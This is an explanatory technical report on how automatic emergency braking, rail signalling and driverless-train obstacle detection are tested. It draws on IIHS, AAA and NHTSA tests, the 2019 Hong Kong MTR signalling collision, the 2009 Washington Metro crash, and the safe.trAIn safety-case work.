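| Wet (grip 0.5) | 47 m | Stops 13 m short | Hits the pedestrian at 29 mph |

To stop within 30 metres on the dry road, the car would have to start braking within 0.46 seconds. That leaves less time to confirm that the object is a person when the image is worst.

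### Night and rain in tests

In 2022, Cicchino, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. Cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but she found no difference on dark roads without street lights. About three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. Crash records cannot show whether the sensors missed the pedestrian or detected them too late to stop, so track tests are a useful complement.

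In January 2025, IIHS published tests in which three cars approached an adult dummy at 25 mph on a dark track. The dummy wore different outfits, some with reflective material. A Honda hit it in 84% of runs and a Mazda in 88%, while a Subaru avoided it in all but one. Reflective clothing, which helps human drivers see pedestrians, tended to make the Honda and the Mazda perform worse, probably because reflective strips appear in the camera image as separate bright patches that look less like a person than the examples the model learned from. The Subaru's results suggest that the problem is solvable, but a test with only one outfit would not have revealed the effect of clothing.

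The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested braking in simulated rain in 2021. Cars approaching a stationary vehicle hit it in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. The engineers sprayed water onto the windscreen in front of the camera, so the tests did not include raindrops in the air ahead or a wet road. In AAA's 2024 tests, newer models avoided every collision at up to 35 mph, but those tests took place in good conditions.

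More recent preliminary results come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, which tests new cars for its consumer ratings. In November 2026, NHTSA's announcement *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reported that 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, but it gave no failure rates.

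### The American braking standard

Carmakers introduced AEB in the United States largely by choice. Twenty of them promised in 2016 to make it nearly universal by 2022, and by the end of 2023 each had fitted it to at least 95% of its vehicles, according to *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French-language Reuters report on Boursorama. The promise did not specify how well the systems had to work in the dark.

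NHTSA adopted performance requirements in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* sets out the main ones for cars and light trucks:

- The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph.
- It must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness.
- It must apply the brakes at speeds up to 90 mph for an imminent collision with a vehicle, and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian.

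At the highest speeds in the avoidance tests, the driver also brakes, but too weakly to prevent the collision. The pedestrian tests use adult and child dummies that cross the road, stand in it or walk along it. Testers repeat some of these tests at night, with low beams and with high beams. Two tests check for false activation at 50 mph, one with a steel plate on the road and one with a gap between two parked cars. In both, the system must not add significant braking.

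NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. It put the cost at $354 million a year and the net benefit at $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, asked NHTSA to reconsider the standard in June 2024. It mainly objects to the 62 mph requirement, which it calls practically impossible with available technology. It also predicts that cars built to meet the standard will brake erratically.

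The stopping formula shows why speed and false braking are linked. With the same delay and dry grip as before, a car needs 17 metres to stop from 25 mph, so the system must trigger braking about 1.6 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle at constant speed. From 62 mph, the car needs 74 metres, and the system must trigger braking 2.7 seconds ahead. Steering around an obstacle takes roughly the same time at either speed. At 62 mph, the system may therefore have to brake while an attentive driver could still change lanes, and it must recognise the obstacle from more than four times as far away as at 25 mph.

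NHTSA's reply, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in the test with a partly hidden pedestrian, but left the standard largely unchanged. The alliance sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed the rule.

In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The agency now doubts whether carmakers can comply in time, and it has asked for evidence on whether the requirements are practicable and how often cars brake without cause. The 2029 deadline remains in force until NHTSA finalizes the change. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking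 Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates call the delay unnecessary.

The new test results support the manufacturers' claim that current cars are not ready, but they do not show that the standard is impossible to meet. NHTSA had allowed more than five years because it expected the technology to improve. To judge whether the standard can be met, outsiders would need to know how the best cars performed and how often those cars braked when nothing was in the way.

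### What a track test misses

FMVSS 127 includes tests in darkness but excludes rain, fog and glare, and its daytime tests avoid driving towards a low sun. These limits make the results repeatable, which matters when a failed test can keep a car off the market. However, a car can comply without any evidence of how it behaves on a wet night.

A few successful runs are weak evidence even for the conditions they cover. If a car avoids the dummy in all five of five runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Engineers also know the dummies, speeds and layouts in advance and can tune the system to them, as the developers of ACAS X could tune their table to a simulator. The reflective clothing tests were informative partly because they changed something that the usual tests hold fixed.

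False braking is even harder to measure on a track. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so one false activation per million miles would mean three million a year. No car could drive enough miles on a test track to confirm a rate that low, and a steel plate and a gap between parked cars are only two of the possible triggers. Truck drivers have told regulators about systems that braked for the shadow of an overpass or for guardrails on a curve, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*. In 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with nothing in the way. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane.

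A manufacturer can find false activations across its fleet by logging every activation, saving a few seconds of sensor data around it, and having people check whether there was anything to brake for. Pedestrians the system missed are much harder to find, because a near miss in which the system did nothing may leave no record.

### Noticing a loss of visibility

An automatic emergency braking (AEB) system should at least detect when its sensors are too impaired to work reliably. NHTSA's 2026 proposal includes a procedure to check that AEB can detect a malfunction and alert the driver. Mud over a radar or a disconnected camera is relatively easy to detect. Glare is harder because the braking software may not be able to distinguish an image in which glare hides a pedestrian from an image of an empty road.

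In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software can detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. Despite its name, the software is a driver assistance system that a person has to supervise. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars and followed four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Four crashes are too few to show how often the system fails, but they raise the question of whether it can recognise when its camera images are too poor to drive by. Tesla relies mainly on cameras, so the software has to judge this from the images themselves.

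Cars with several kinds of sensor can compare them. Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, tried this on a small indoor test car with a depth camera and a lidar. When the two disagree about the distance to a stop sign, the software calculates a corrected distance from recent measurements and blends it with the camera's current one:

distance used = (1 − w) × camera distance + w × corrected distance.

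The weight w is 0 while the disagreement between the camera and lidar is below a lower limit, then rises with the disagreement until it reaches 1 at an upper limit. For example, the limits might be 0.2 and 0.6 metres, with the weight rising evenly between them. If the camera reads 2.0 metres and the lidar 1.6, the disagreement is 0.4 metres and w is 0.5. If the corrected distance is 1.7 metres, the car uses 1.85 metres, halfway between the camera reading and the corrected distance. When the sensors agree, the car uses the camera reading unchanged, so the correction does no harm in good conditions.

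Tsai and colleagues recorded 67,821 measurements at walking pace and corrupted some of them. Under the strongest corruption, their forecasting method had a typical error of 0.323, compared with 0.498 for the best of the other methods they tried. They also tested an image patch that stopped the detector from recognising the sign. Without the defence, the attack succeeded in half of the trials when the patch was active for half a second and in all of them at three seconds. With the defence, the car stopped more reliably and braked sooner.

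The method depends on the lidar working when the camera does not. If there is no lidar reading, the software sets w to 1 and relies on the corrected distance unchecked. Dense fog can also degrade both sensors at once, so that both miss a pedestrian at 40 metres and both indicate that the road is clear.

A system can partly avoid this by checking whether it can detect things that should be there. If it normally detects lane markings 60 metres ahead and now loses them at 20, it should treat an empty image as unreliable. A self-driving car can then slow down, but basic AEB can do little more than warn the driver that it may not work. The driver may therefore lose a layer of protection in the conditions where they also see worst.

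### Altered signs in bad weather

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined the combined effects of weather and interference. The researchers, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. AEB brakes for vehicles and people, not signs, but it depends on the same kind of camera-based recognition.

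They ran five publicly available image recognition models on each camera frame and averaged the models' confidence that a stop sign was present, counting any confidence below 0.20 as zero. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car was within 25.55 metres of the sign, its stopping distance, and then remain at or above 0.75. This criterion is demanding, because if four models are 90% confident and the fifth scores zero, the average is only 0.72.

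The stopping distance assumes a dry road and a one-second reaction. For a wet road, the researchers calculated about 51 metres, but they used a friction coefficient of 0.25, which is very low for rain. With 0.5, the same formula gives 32 metres. They used the dry-road distance in all the simulations, so the results in rain are, if anything, too lenient.

The first 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. A second set of 1,056 used more extreme weather and more kinds of interference, including graffiti and signs with altered colour, contrast and texture. Among the weather conditions, fog and a low sun had the largest effect. The table shows some of the failures that the researchers describe in detail.

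| Simulated conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it settled above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance partly hiding the sign, clear day | About 0 | 13.5 m |
| The same ambulance, rainy night | About 0 | 12.5 m |
| The same ambulance, night with cloud, rain and fog | About 0 | 11–12 m |
| Altered sign, bright clear day | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered sign, low sun ahead | 0.40 | 8 m |
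| Altered sign, dense fog and low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |
| Tree partly hiding the sign, heavy rain, fog and low sun | 0.70 | 8 m |

With a one-second reaction time, a car at 30 mph travels 13.4 metres before it begins to brake. In all these cases, it would reach the sign at or close to full speed.

Vassilev and colleagues conclude that combined stresses make recognition worse, but their examples support this less clearly than their summary suggests. The ambulance delayed recognition to 13.5 metres in perfect weather, and adding night, cloud, rain and fog shortened that distance by only about two metres. The ambulance may have blocked the view until then, in which case a better model would not have helped. The altered sign scored 0.40 at the stopping distance both on a bright day and in what the researchers call severe glare from a low sun ahead. However, they set the sun in the glare test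 10 degrees below the horizon, which they treat as night elsewhere. Dense fog lowered the altered sign's score to almost nothing, but they do not give the result for an unaltered sign in the same fog.

Separating the effects of two stresses, such as fog and an altered sign, takes four runs: one with neither stress, one with each alone, and one with both. Suppose a model recognises a sign at 40 metres in clear weather, 32 in fog, and 30 when the sign has been altered. If the two losses added up, it would recognise an altered sign in fog at 22 metres. A result of 12 metres would mean that the combination reduces the distance by another 10 metres, and that testing each stress alone would make the model seem safer than it is.

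Confidence also fluctuated as the car approached. For the altered sign on a bright day, it fell from 0.65 to 0.15, rose to 0.70, and then fell to 0.42 at 16.5 metres. If braking depended on the latest frame alone, the car could start to brake and then release the brakes. A test that records only whether the system ever recognised the sign would miss these fluctuations.

A small test used a real car and a person standing partly in front of a stop sign. At 10 mph, the models recognised the sign at 28 metres, but their average confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres before recovering at 7 metres. At 25 mph, all five models detected nothing until the car was inside its 19-metre stopping distance. They all made the same mistake, so the usual warning, disagreement between the models, was absent.

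These two runs do not confirm the effects of weather, and the difference between them may come from where the person stood rather than the speed. The five models were trained on general photographs, not specifically for driving, so their failure rates probably differ from a production car's. The fluctuating confidence and the misses shared by all five models are still worth testing for in any camera system.

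### Searching for combinations

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Using five levels of each weather setting instead of three, and all 12 of the researchers' kinds of interference plus an unobstructed sign, would increase the number of scenarios from 972 to 40,625. Vassilev and colleagues suggest random sampling or a search that concentrates on conditions where the models already perform poorly.

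Search methods can get stuck on one kind of failure. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier program, AV-Fuzzer, kept producing the same type of crash because it favoured scenarios in which vehicles were already close together. Their own program first looks for conflicts, in which two vehicles reach the same place within a short time of each other. For example, if another car crosses the test vehicle's path four seconds after it has passed, the program narrows the gap by making that car 1 metre per second faster from the start of the scenario, and repeats the process over several rounds. It keeps the scenarios with the most conflicts, then changes them further to turn the conflicts into collisions.

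In simulated tests on Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system, the method found up to 12 types of collision on straight roads, compared with 6 for AV-Fuzzer and 10 for MOSAT, two other programs. Without the restriction to straight roads, it found 14, compared with 11 for the program Legend. The claim in the paper's summary that the method doubles the variety of collisions is therefore true only in comparison with AV-Fuzzer. The method records only collisions that the self-driving system caused, which removes many unavoidable crashes, but unlike adaptive stress testing, it does not favour more probable scenarios.

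Chen and colleagues vary only the speeds and lane changes of other vehicles. Testers could add fog, sun height, road grip and dirt on the camera to the same search, which might show that a late lane change is harmless by day but causes a crash in low sun. The results would depend on how well the simulator reproduces those conditions. The one that Vassilev and colleagues used simplifies weather and leaves out the motion blur that real cameras produce at speed. A search would readily turn up failures that result from such errors and could not happen on a real road, so engineers would need to repeat the most important failures on a track, with real water and glare.

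## Hong Kong, 2019: a train collision during tests of new signalling

While automatic emergency braking may do nothing when its sensors cannot detect what is ahead, rail signalling must stop trains when it loses information about a train or a stretch of track. That rule failed on Hong Kong's Tsuen Wan line on 18 March 2019. MTR, the city's metro operator, was rehearsing a computer failure on its new signalling system when the backup computer sent two trains without passengers onto the same crossover, where they collided. The signalling used conventional software, not AI.

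Two investigations agree on the cause. The Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), which regulates Hong Kong's railways, carried out one and reported it in *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019). A panel that MTR set up carried out the other, and its report is annexed to a government paper, the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *2019年3月18日港鐵荃灣綫新信號系統測試事故* (2019).

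### Permission to move

An interlocking grants a train a route only if every section of the route is free, no other train holds a route that conflicts with it, and the points are locked in the right position. It needs the trains' positions to check these conditions.

The traditional method of detecting trains is the track circuit, which sends a small current along the rails to a receiver. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the current, and the section registers as occupied. Engineers call this design fail-safe because a broken wire or a power cut also stops the current, so the section registers as occupied and the signal stays red.

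The Tsuen Wan line's old signalling divides the track into fixed blocks and allows one train in each. The new system uses communications-based train control, in which trains report their positions and speeds by radio and a computer called a zone controller works out how far each train may go. A train travelling at 20 metres per second, with a two-second delay and braking at 1 metre per second squared, needs 240 metres to stop, so it can follow the train ahead at a little more than that distance. With fixed blocks, it would also have to stay out of the whole block that the train ahead occupies. MTR expected new signalling to raise the capacity of seven lines by about 10%, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Updated background brief on upgrading signalling system for railway lines* (2021).

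The fail-safe rule is harder to apply to radio reports. If a train travelling at 20 metres per second sends no reports for five seconds, it could be anywhere between its last reported position and a point 100 metres further on. The zone controller has to keep that whole stretch closed, plus a margin in case the train has sped up.

Crossovers, which connect one main track to another, need their own protection, so the new system records which trains and routes are using each one. This record is called conflict zone data. Without it, the zone controller cannot detect that two routes conflict at a crossover.

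### The third computer

Most signalling systems of this kind have two zone controllers for each area. Computer A controls the area, and computer B holds the same data and takes over if A fails. MTR asked for a third, computer C, in a different station with its own power supply, to keep trains running if both A and B failed. The contractor, a joint venture of Alstom and Thales, had never supplied this arrangement.

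A third computer adds little if the same fault stops all three. Suppose A and B are each out of action for one hour in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both will be out for one hour in 100 million. But if 1% of A's failures come from corrupted data that also stops B, both will be out for about one hour in a million, a hundred times as often. A third computer that copies the same data will usually fail with them.

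The contract therefore required the contractor to avoid such shared failures. C would receive only some of A's data, ten times a second, and rebuild the rest when it took over. EMSD lists six kinds of data that A and B were not to pass on, including conflict zones and the control of points and signals. To rebuild a conflict zone, C had to collect current information from trackside equipment, such as which trains were using the zone and whether it contained anything that was not communicating, and then combine this with fixed information in its own database, such as the zone's identification number.

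In June 2017, the contractor discovered that its software was copying everything to C. Programmers changed it the following month and made three mistakes:

- They did not record in the design documents that conflict zone data would no longer be copied.
- They made a coding error, so the part of the program that should have rebuilt the data never ran.
- They let C take control even if it had no conflict zone data.

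The third mistake was to treat missing data as permission to proceed. Suppose a program checks each conflict zone on its list and refuses a route if another train is using one of them. If the list is empty, the program never refuses a route. A fail-safe version would first compare the list with the fixed database and keep every train stopped if a zone was missing. C's database held the zones' identification numbers, so C probably had enough information for that check.

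### Ten minutes on computer C

MTR's staff were practising how to keep trains running after a double computer failure during the morning rush. The original plan was to use 4 trains, but MTR used 34 to make the drill realistic and told the contractor in advance.

At about 2:34 a.m., the testers switched off A and then B. C took over, cancelled every route and stopped every train, as intended. A controller then had to restart the trains one by one with a "depart" command.

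At 2:41:32, the controller sent the command to a train at platform 2 of Central station, and C set a route for it over the crossover towards Admiralty, the next station. At 2:43:53, the controller cancelled the fixed order of platforms so that a second train, which was waiting to enter Central, could use the empty platform 1. This was a routine change, and the interlocking should have held the second train until the crossover was clear. Eight seconds after the change, C set a conflicting route and both trains moved off in automatic mode.

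The driver of the arriving train saw the departing train and pressed the emergency stop, but his train was still moving at 19 km/h when it hit the side of the other, which was travelling at 31 km/h. The collision damaged three cars of the departing train and partly derailed the first car of the arriving train. Both drivers went to hospital, one with a grazed knee, and left the same day. The line between Central and Admiralty stayed closed for two days.

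### Why the tests missed it

Computers A, B and C had identical hardware and software, and a plug on each one set its role. The contractor had already run many simulations of the shared software, so it did not repeat them for C and tested only the handover. But C's role required it to rebuild data, which A never had to do, so running A without trouble, for however long, could not test that part of the program. Ladkin gives a similar example of a debugging mode that no earlier customer had triggered.

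The design documents made the gap harder to find. They listed other data that C would not receive, such as route requests and the limits of trains' permission to move, but did not mention conflict zones. Testers working from the documents therefore had no reason to check whether C had rebuilt the zones.

From October 2018, the contractor's safety documents allowed handovers to C with any number of trains, and several tests confirmed that C could take over and keep trains running. A computer that has lost its conflict protection can easily pass such a test, because it no longer holds trains back for conflicting routes. To expose the fault, a tester had to request two conflicting routes while C was in control and check that it rejected one. EMSD found no full simulation of conflicting routes after a handover to C, either before delivery or on the line.

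The eight earlier drills did not show that C was safe either. They covered events such as broken trains, faulty points and power cuts, and EMSD lists only the ninth as a zone controller failure. MTR's panel concluded that using 34 trains did not cause the collision, since it could have happened with two, but that it made the fault more likely to appear.

After the collision, investigators reproduced it by running the same software in simulators in Hong Kong and Toronto, so the contractor could have found the fault without moving a train. Roderick Smith, a railway safety expert who advised EMSD, observed that a simulation is only as good as the situations its designers imagine. In this case, though, the contractor only had to repeat one of the most basic tests of an interlocking, sending two trains towards the same crossover, with a different computer in charge.

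### Warnings about the software

An independent safety assessor hired by MTR warned in October 2018 that weaknesses in the contractor's safety process could lead to an accident. In February and March 2019, the assessor added that the system did not appear to comply fully with international standards. Many potentially unsafe anomalies had also turned up in the core software after it received its safety certificate.

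MTR postponed the opening by six months but continued the drills. The assessor's job was to decide whether the system was ready for passengers, so he did not have to approve the tests. One of EMSD's consultants found that people had misread a PowerPoint presentation as authorisation for the drills.

MTR's panel argued that nobody had identified a specific danger that would have justified stopping, and EMSD's experts agreed that MTR had received no clear advice to stop. More checking might not have helped. The extra software checks that followed the assessor's first warning missed the fault, and EMSD's consultants doubted that an independent audit, which was planned for February but was late, would have found it. However, general doubts about how a contractor writes software are a good reason to limit the number of trains in a test, even if nobody can identify the faulty code.

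The South China Morning Post's *Row erupts MTR Corp blames French software supplier Thales* reports lawmaker Michael Tien as saying that MTR blamed Thales for not simulating the drill, and that Thales replied that MTR had never asked for it. Two MTR directors chaired the company's panel, which concentrated on the contractor's mistakes. EMSD accepted the panel's account of the cause but added that MTR should have avoided relying too heavily on the contractor, especially for a non-standard design.

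The government later decided that the new system would open with only A and B, and that MTR would consider C at a later stage.

### Washington, 2009: a stopped train that disappeared

In Hong Kong, the trains' positions were known but the conflict protection was missing, whereas the Washington Metro's signalling failed to detect a train. On 22 June 2009, a train ran into another that had stopped near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The NTSB traced the collision to a faulty track circuit. A stray signal from the circuit's own electronics was reaching the receiver by another path, so the receiver indicated clear track even when a train's wheels connected the rails. The fail-safe design assumed that a fault would remove the signal, so sensor degradation that imitated the signal looked normal. Workers had replaced part of the circuit five days earlier, and it had repeatedly failed to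 detect trains since then. Most of those trains rolled on into the next section, where the system detected them again. The train that was hit had stopped entirely within the faulty section, and the system signalled the train behind to proceed at full speed.

### Evidence for a signalling change

These accidents suggest what a railway should test before it relies on new or altered signalling.

| Condition | Test | Safe result |
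|---|---|---|
| Failover | Switch control between every pair of computers, then request conflicting routes | The system refuses the second route |
| Stale data | Freeze or delay position reports | The system closes all the track a train could have reached |
| Missing data | Delete conflict zones or speed limits from a backup | The backup keeps trains stopped |
| Mixed old and new equipment | After replacing a part, connect the rails at several points in the section | The section shows as occupied each time |
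| Trials without passengers | Begin with two trains, low speeds and large gaps | A fault can appear without a collision |

Testing every failover state can be practical. Three computers allow six handovers (A to B, A to C, B to A and so on). If an area has ten conflict zones, each with four pairs of conflicting routes, and testers request each pair in both orders after every handover, they need 10 × 4 × 2 × 6 = 480 tests. A simulator could probably run them in a few days. Engineers had only about two hours a night on the line, so at ten minutes each, the tests would have taken about 40 nights. It makes sense to run all 480 in the simulator and repeat a sample with trains.

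Fault injection, or causing faults on purpose, covers the rows on stale and missing data. Deleting C's conflict zone data before a handover would have revealed that C could take control without that data, even if the programmers had written the rebuilding code correctly. Fault injection could also expose a program that keeps working with old data. Network Rail's *Manchester East SCC* (2016) describes control software in which one module had no watchdog, a timer that raises an alarm when a program stops responding. If the module crashed, the main system kept running without reporting a fault.

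Two other British cases involved missing data. On the Cambrian lines in 2017, a signalling computer restarted without the temporary speed limits it should have sent to trains, while a screen showed signallers that the limits were in place. *Summary of Learning 9* (2023), from the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), says that the safety assurance process had missed errors made during software development. In the other case, described in the report *Special Investigation*, engineers had prepared control data for a new signal that did not account for whether certain sections of track ahead were occupied. Checking and testing by a main contractor and two subcontractors did not catch the omission before the signal entered service.

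Trials without passengers still put drivers and staff at risk, so they need their own safety case. MTR's panel recommended that the independent assessor's work cover tests with trains. It also recommended that MTR be able to simulate more situations in Hong Kong, which until then was possible only in the contractor's overseas laboratory.

### AI behind an interlocking

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues at Alstom report that railways keep AI out of safety-critical functions, but it can still be used for traffic management. After a breakdown, someone has to decide which trains go first, which use another platform and which to cancel. An AI system could propose routes or a new timetable, and a conventional interlocking would check each route and reject any that was unsafe.

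The safety argument does not depend on how good the AI is. If none of the routes now in force conflict, and the interlocking grants a new route only if it conflicts with none of them, there will still be no conflict afterwards, whatever the AI requested. The same reasoning applies to every later request. Engineers therefore have to prove that the interlocking meets SIL 4, the strictest safety level, and that the AI cannot bypass it or change the data it relies on. They don't have to prove that the neural network meets SIL 4.

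The Hong Kong collision shows how much depends on the first of those proofs. The controller's change of platform was a normal traffic management decision, the kind an AI system might make hundreds of times a day. If the AI requested unusual combinations of routes more often than human controllers do, it could expose interlocking faults that had gone unnoticed for years. Testers should send the interlocking random and deliberately conflicting requests before connecting the AI to it.

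An interlocking also does not prevent a bad plan. Suppose a single-track line has a station with two tracks, and an eastbound train is waiting on each. The AI sends a westbound train into the single-track section east of the station, and the interlocking allows it because the section is empty. Now the westbound train cannot enter the station and neither eastbound train can leave, so at least one train must reverse. Passengers may be stuck for an hour even though every move was safe.

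An AI with the wrong goal can produce a plan that is workable but poor. Suppose an express with 600 passengers and a local train with 150 both need to cross a junction. Sending the express first would delay the local by five minutes, while sending the local first would delay the express by three. An AI that minimises the total delay to trains would send the local first, which delays passengers by a total of 1,800 minutes instead of 750.

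In 2020, MTR postponed new signalling on another line, the East Rail Line, because of a fault outside the interlocking, in the software that supervises trains. MTR Corporation attributed it to an overloaded module that was not safety-critical. Other parts of the system would have prevented accidents, but the fault could have disrupted passengers' journeys. The International Railway Journal's *Hong Kong East Rail Line signalling upgrade to launch following review* reports that MTR and the supplier, Siemens, had regarded the problem as temporarily resolved once they had identified a fix. The investigators called that judgement flawed and said that Siemens should have fully investigated the fault's likelihood and effects. An AI traffic manager needs at least that much evidence about its faults, even if it cannot cause a collision.

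Workload is also likely to be a problem during disruption. If an AI system changes its plan every minute and a dispatcher has to approve each version, the dispatcher may stop checking properly. In the Hong Kong drill, the controller already had to restart the trains individually after the handover. A useful test would give dispatchers the same disruption with and without the AI, and measure their workload and the service's recovery time as well as the average delay.

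AI4REALNET, an EU research project that began in 2023, is studying AI for railways, power grids and air traffic. Its railway work covers both AI that advises a dispatcher and AI that reschedules trains itself under human supervision. The project uses Flatland, a simulator in which trains share a grid of tracks and break down at random. Flatland does not allow a train to enter an occupied cell, so it works like a perfect interlocking. Researchers can use it to test whether an AI system reduces delays and avoids gridlock, but it leaves out much of what makes real disruption difficult, such as late position reports, radio calls and a backup computer with incomplete data.

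The arrangement also stops working if the interlocking is unavailable. EMSD's *Highlights of RB’s work* for 2020/2021 describes the regulator's review of tests on the East Rail Line in which the new interlocking had shut down. When this happens in service, staff may have to authorise train movements by radio under special procedures. If an AI system keeps suggesting movements during the shutdown, the interlocking cannot block unsafe ones. The AI system should either stop making suggestions or itself meet the safety requirements that the interlocking normally meets.

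## Obstacle detection for driverless trains

An interlocking prevents collisions between trains, but it has no information about a fallen tree or a child on the line. On most railways, the driver watches for these. A driverless train needs sensors and software that can recognise almost anything that might be on the track. Engineers generally use machine learning for this, so obstacle detection could give learned models a safety-critical role on the railway.

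Railways use grades of automation (GoA) to describe how much of the driver's work a train does itself. The definitions below come from *Safe.trAIn*, a project summary by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS.

| Grade | Who does what |
|---|---|
| GoA 0 | The driver drives by sight, without automation |
| GoA 1 | The driver drives and operates the doors, with some assistance, for example with braking |
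| GoA 2 | The train runs itself between stops, but the driver starts it and operates the doors |
| GoA 3 | There is no driver, but an attendant operates the doors and can take over |
| GoA 4 | There are no driving staff on board, but a control centre can intervene |

Some metros have run at GoA 4 for decades. Paris has had a driverless line since 1998, as Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) note in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. These lines keep people off the track with barriers and platform doors, so their trains have little need for obstacle detection. Ordinary railways have level crossings, track workers and trespassers. Official safety assessments count accidents and leave out suicides, but *RailGoerl24* (2025), which describes an image dataset for training person detectors, points out that this makes no difference to developers,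 because camera images don't show why someone is on the track.

### Seeing 600 metres ahead

A train's stopping distance follows the same formula as a car's, but steel wheels have little grip on steel rails, so trains brake much more gently. The table assumes a two-second delay before the brakes take hold and uses two illustrative braking rates. The lower rate is closer to a heavy freight train's.

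| Speed | Stopping distance at 1 m/s² | Stopping distance at 0.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 38 m | 62 m |
| 80 km/h | 291 m | 538 m |
| 120 km/h | 622 m | 1,178 m |
| 160 km/h | 1,077 m | 2,064 m |

In a camera image 3,840 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, a person 1.8 metres tall and 600 metres away would be about 11 pixels high and 3 pixels wide. A telephoto lens covering 10 degrees would make the person 66 pixels high, but it might miss them on a bend. On a curve with a radius of 1,000 metres, a point 600 metres along the track is about 17 degrees to the side of the train's current heading.

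The system also has to work out which track an object is on, or it will brake for trains on the neighbouring line. *RailVQA* (2026), a benchmark for visual understanding in automatic trains, reports that older detection methods often gave false alarms, and that newer ones often fail to connect what the camera shows with how quickly the train can stop.

Human drivers cannot see 600 metres ahead on every bend, so developers need to know how well drivers detect obstacles. European rules allow a simplified safety approval for a computer vision system if its functions and interfaces are similar to those of the driver it replaces. Tagiew and Balaji (2025) point out that few measurements of driver performance had been published for comparison. Their paper, *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, provides 711, covering drivers' reaction times and their distance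 from the obstacle at different speeds and for obstacles of different sizes and colours. Drivers in these controlled experiments may have been more alert than on an ordinary shift, so the benchmark could be somewhat strict.

### The safe.trAIn system

The German project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens, ran from January 2022 to March 2025 and studied how to show that a driverless regional train is safe. Zeller (2025), in a presentation for Siemens titled *safe.trAIn*, says the perception system has to detect people on the track and heavy obstacles, such as trees, rocks and cars, that could injure passengers in a collision.

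The project aimed for a system that is, overall, as good as a driver. It translated this into a 1% probability of failure on demand, so the system may miss one obstacle in a hundred. To support that figure with 95% confidence, testers need about 300 independent encounters without a miss, or about 475 with one miss. Those numbers are manageable, but if 1% of the 300 encounters were in fog, only three would test the system in those conditions.

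A failure rate per obstacle is not a tolerable hazard rate, which is the limit per hour. The two are linked by

hazard rate = obstacles per hour × probability of missing one.

If a train met two obstacles a day, a detection system that missed 1% of them would miss one every 50 days on average. If the train met one every 100,000 hours, the same system would have 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3. Any claim about the hourly failure rate therefore needs good data on how often trains meet obstacles.

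The system uses cameras, lidar, satellite positioning and a map. Several programs, including a conventional detector and one or more learned models, look for obstacles. Another learned model, the track detector, labels each pixel of the camera image as track or not track. A fusion stage combines the results. Monitors check the components while the train is running.

The project also developed a way to describe a railway's operational design domain (ODD), including weather and infrastructure, and turned it into a German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004. The ODD needs precise limits because, if it only lists "light fog", developers could test with a visibility of 1,000 metres and operators could run trains with a visibility of 300 metres.

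### Twenty-two concerns

The safety case uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that divides a claim into smaller claims until each has evidence to support it. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes how the project organised the AI part of the argument around 22 concerns, which are weaknesses typical of learned models. The argument has to show that each concern is sufficiently under control.

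Engineers first break a concern into smaller goals specific to the train, then set a requirement they can check for each goal, and finally collect evidence that the requirement is met. For example, if the concern is a lack of robustness, one goal might be that the track detector still finds the rails in heavy rain. The requirement might be that it labels at least 98% of track pixels correctly in those conditions, and the evidence would be test results on rainy images.

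The 98% threshold is the weak point because nobody can calculate from the train's safety target how many wrong pixels are acceptable. Zeller and Schnitzer therefore recommend that railway, safety and AI specialists set such thresholds together. They also acknowledge that lists of concerns like theirs may not be complete.

| Evidence | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Tests of the trained model | Over- and underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness |
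| Checks on the data | Bias, wrong labels, poor coverage, poor separation of training and test data |
| Reviews and documents | Inadequate ODD, performance requirements, documentation, transparency, data sources, understanding of the data, or model design |
| Tests of hardware, integration and operation | AI-related hardware problems, integration faults, problems with data in service |
| No sufficient evidence from the project | Gap between synthetic and real data, corner cases, uncertainty, data drift |
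| Not considered relevant | Concept drift |

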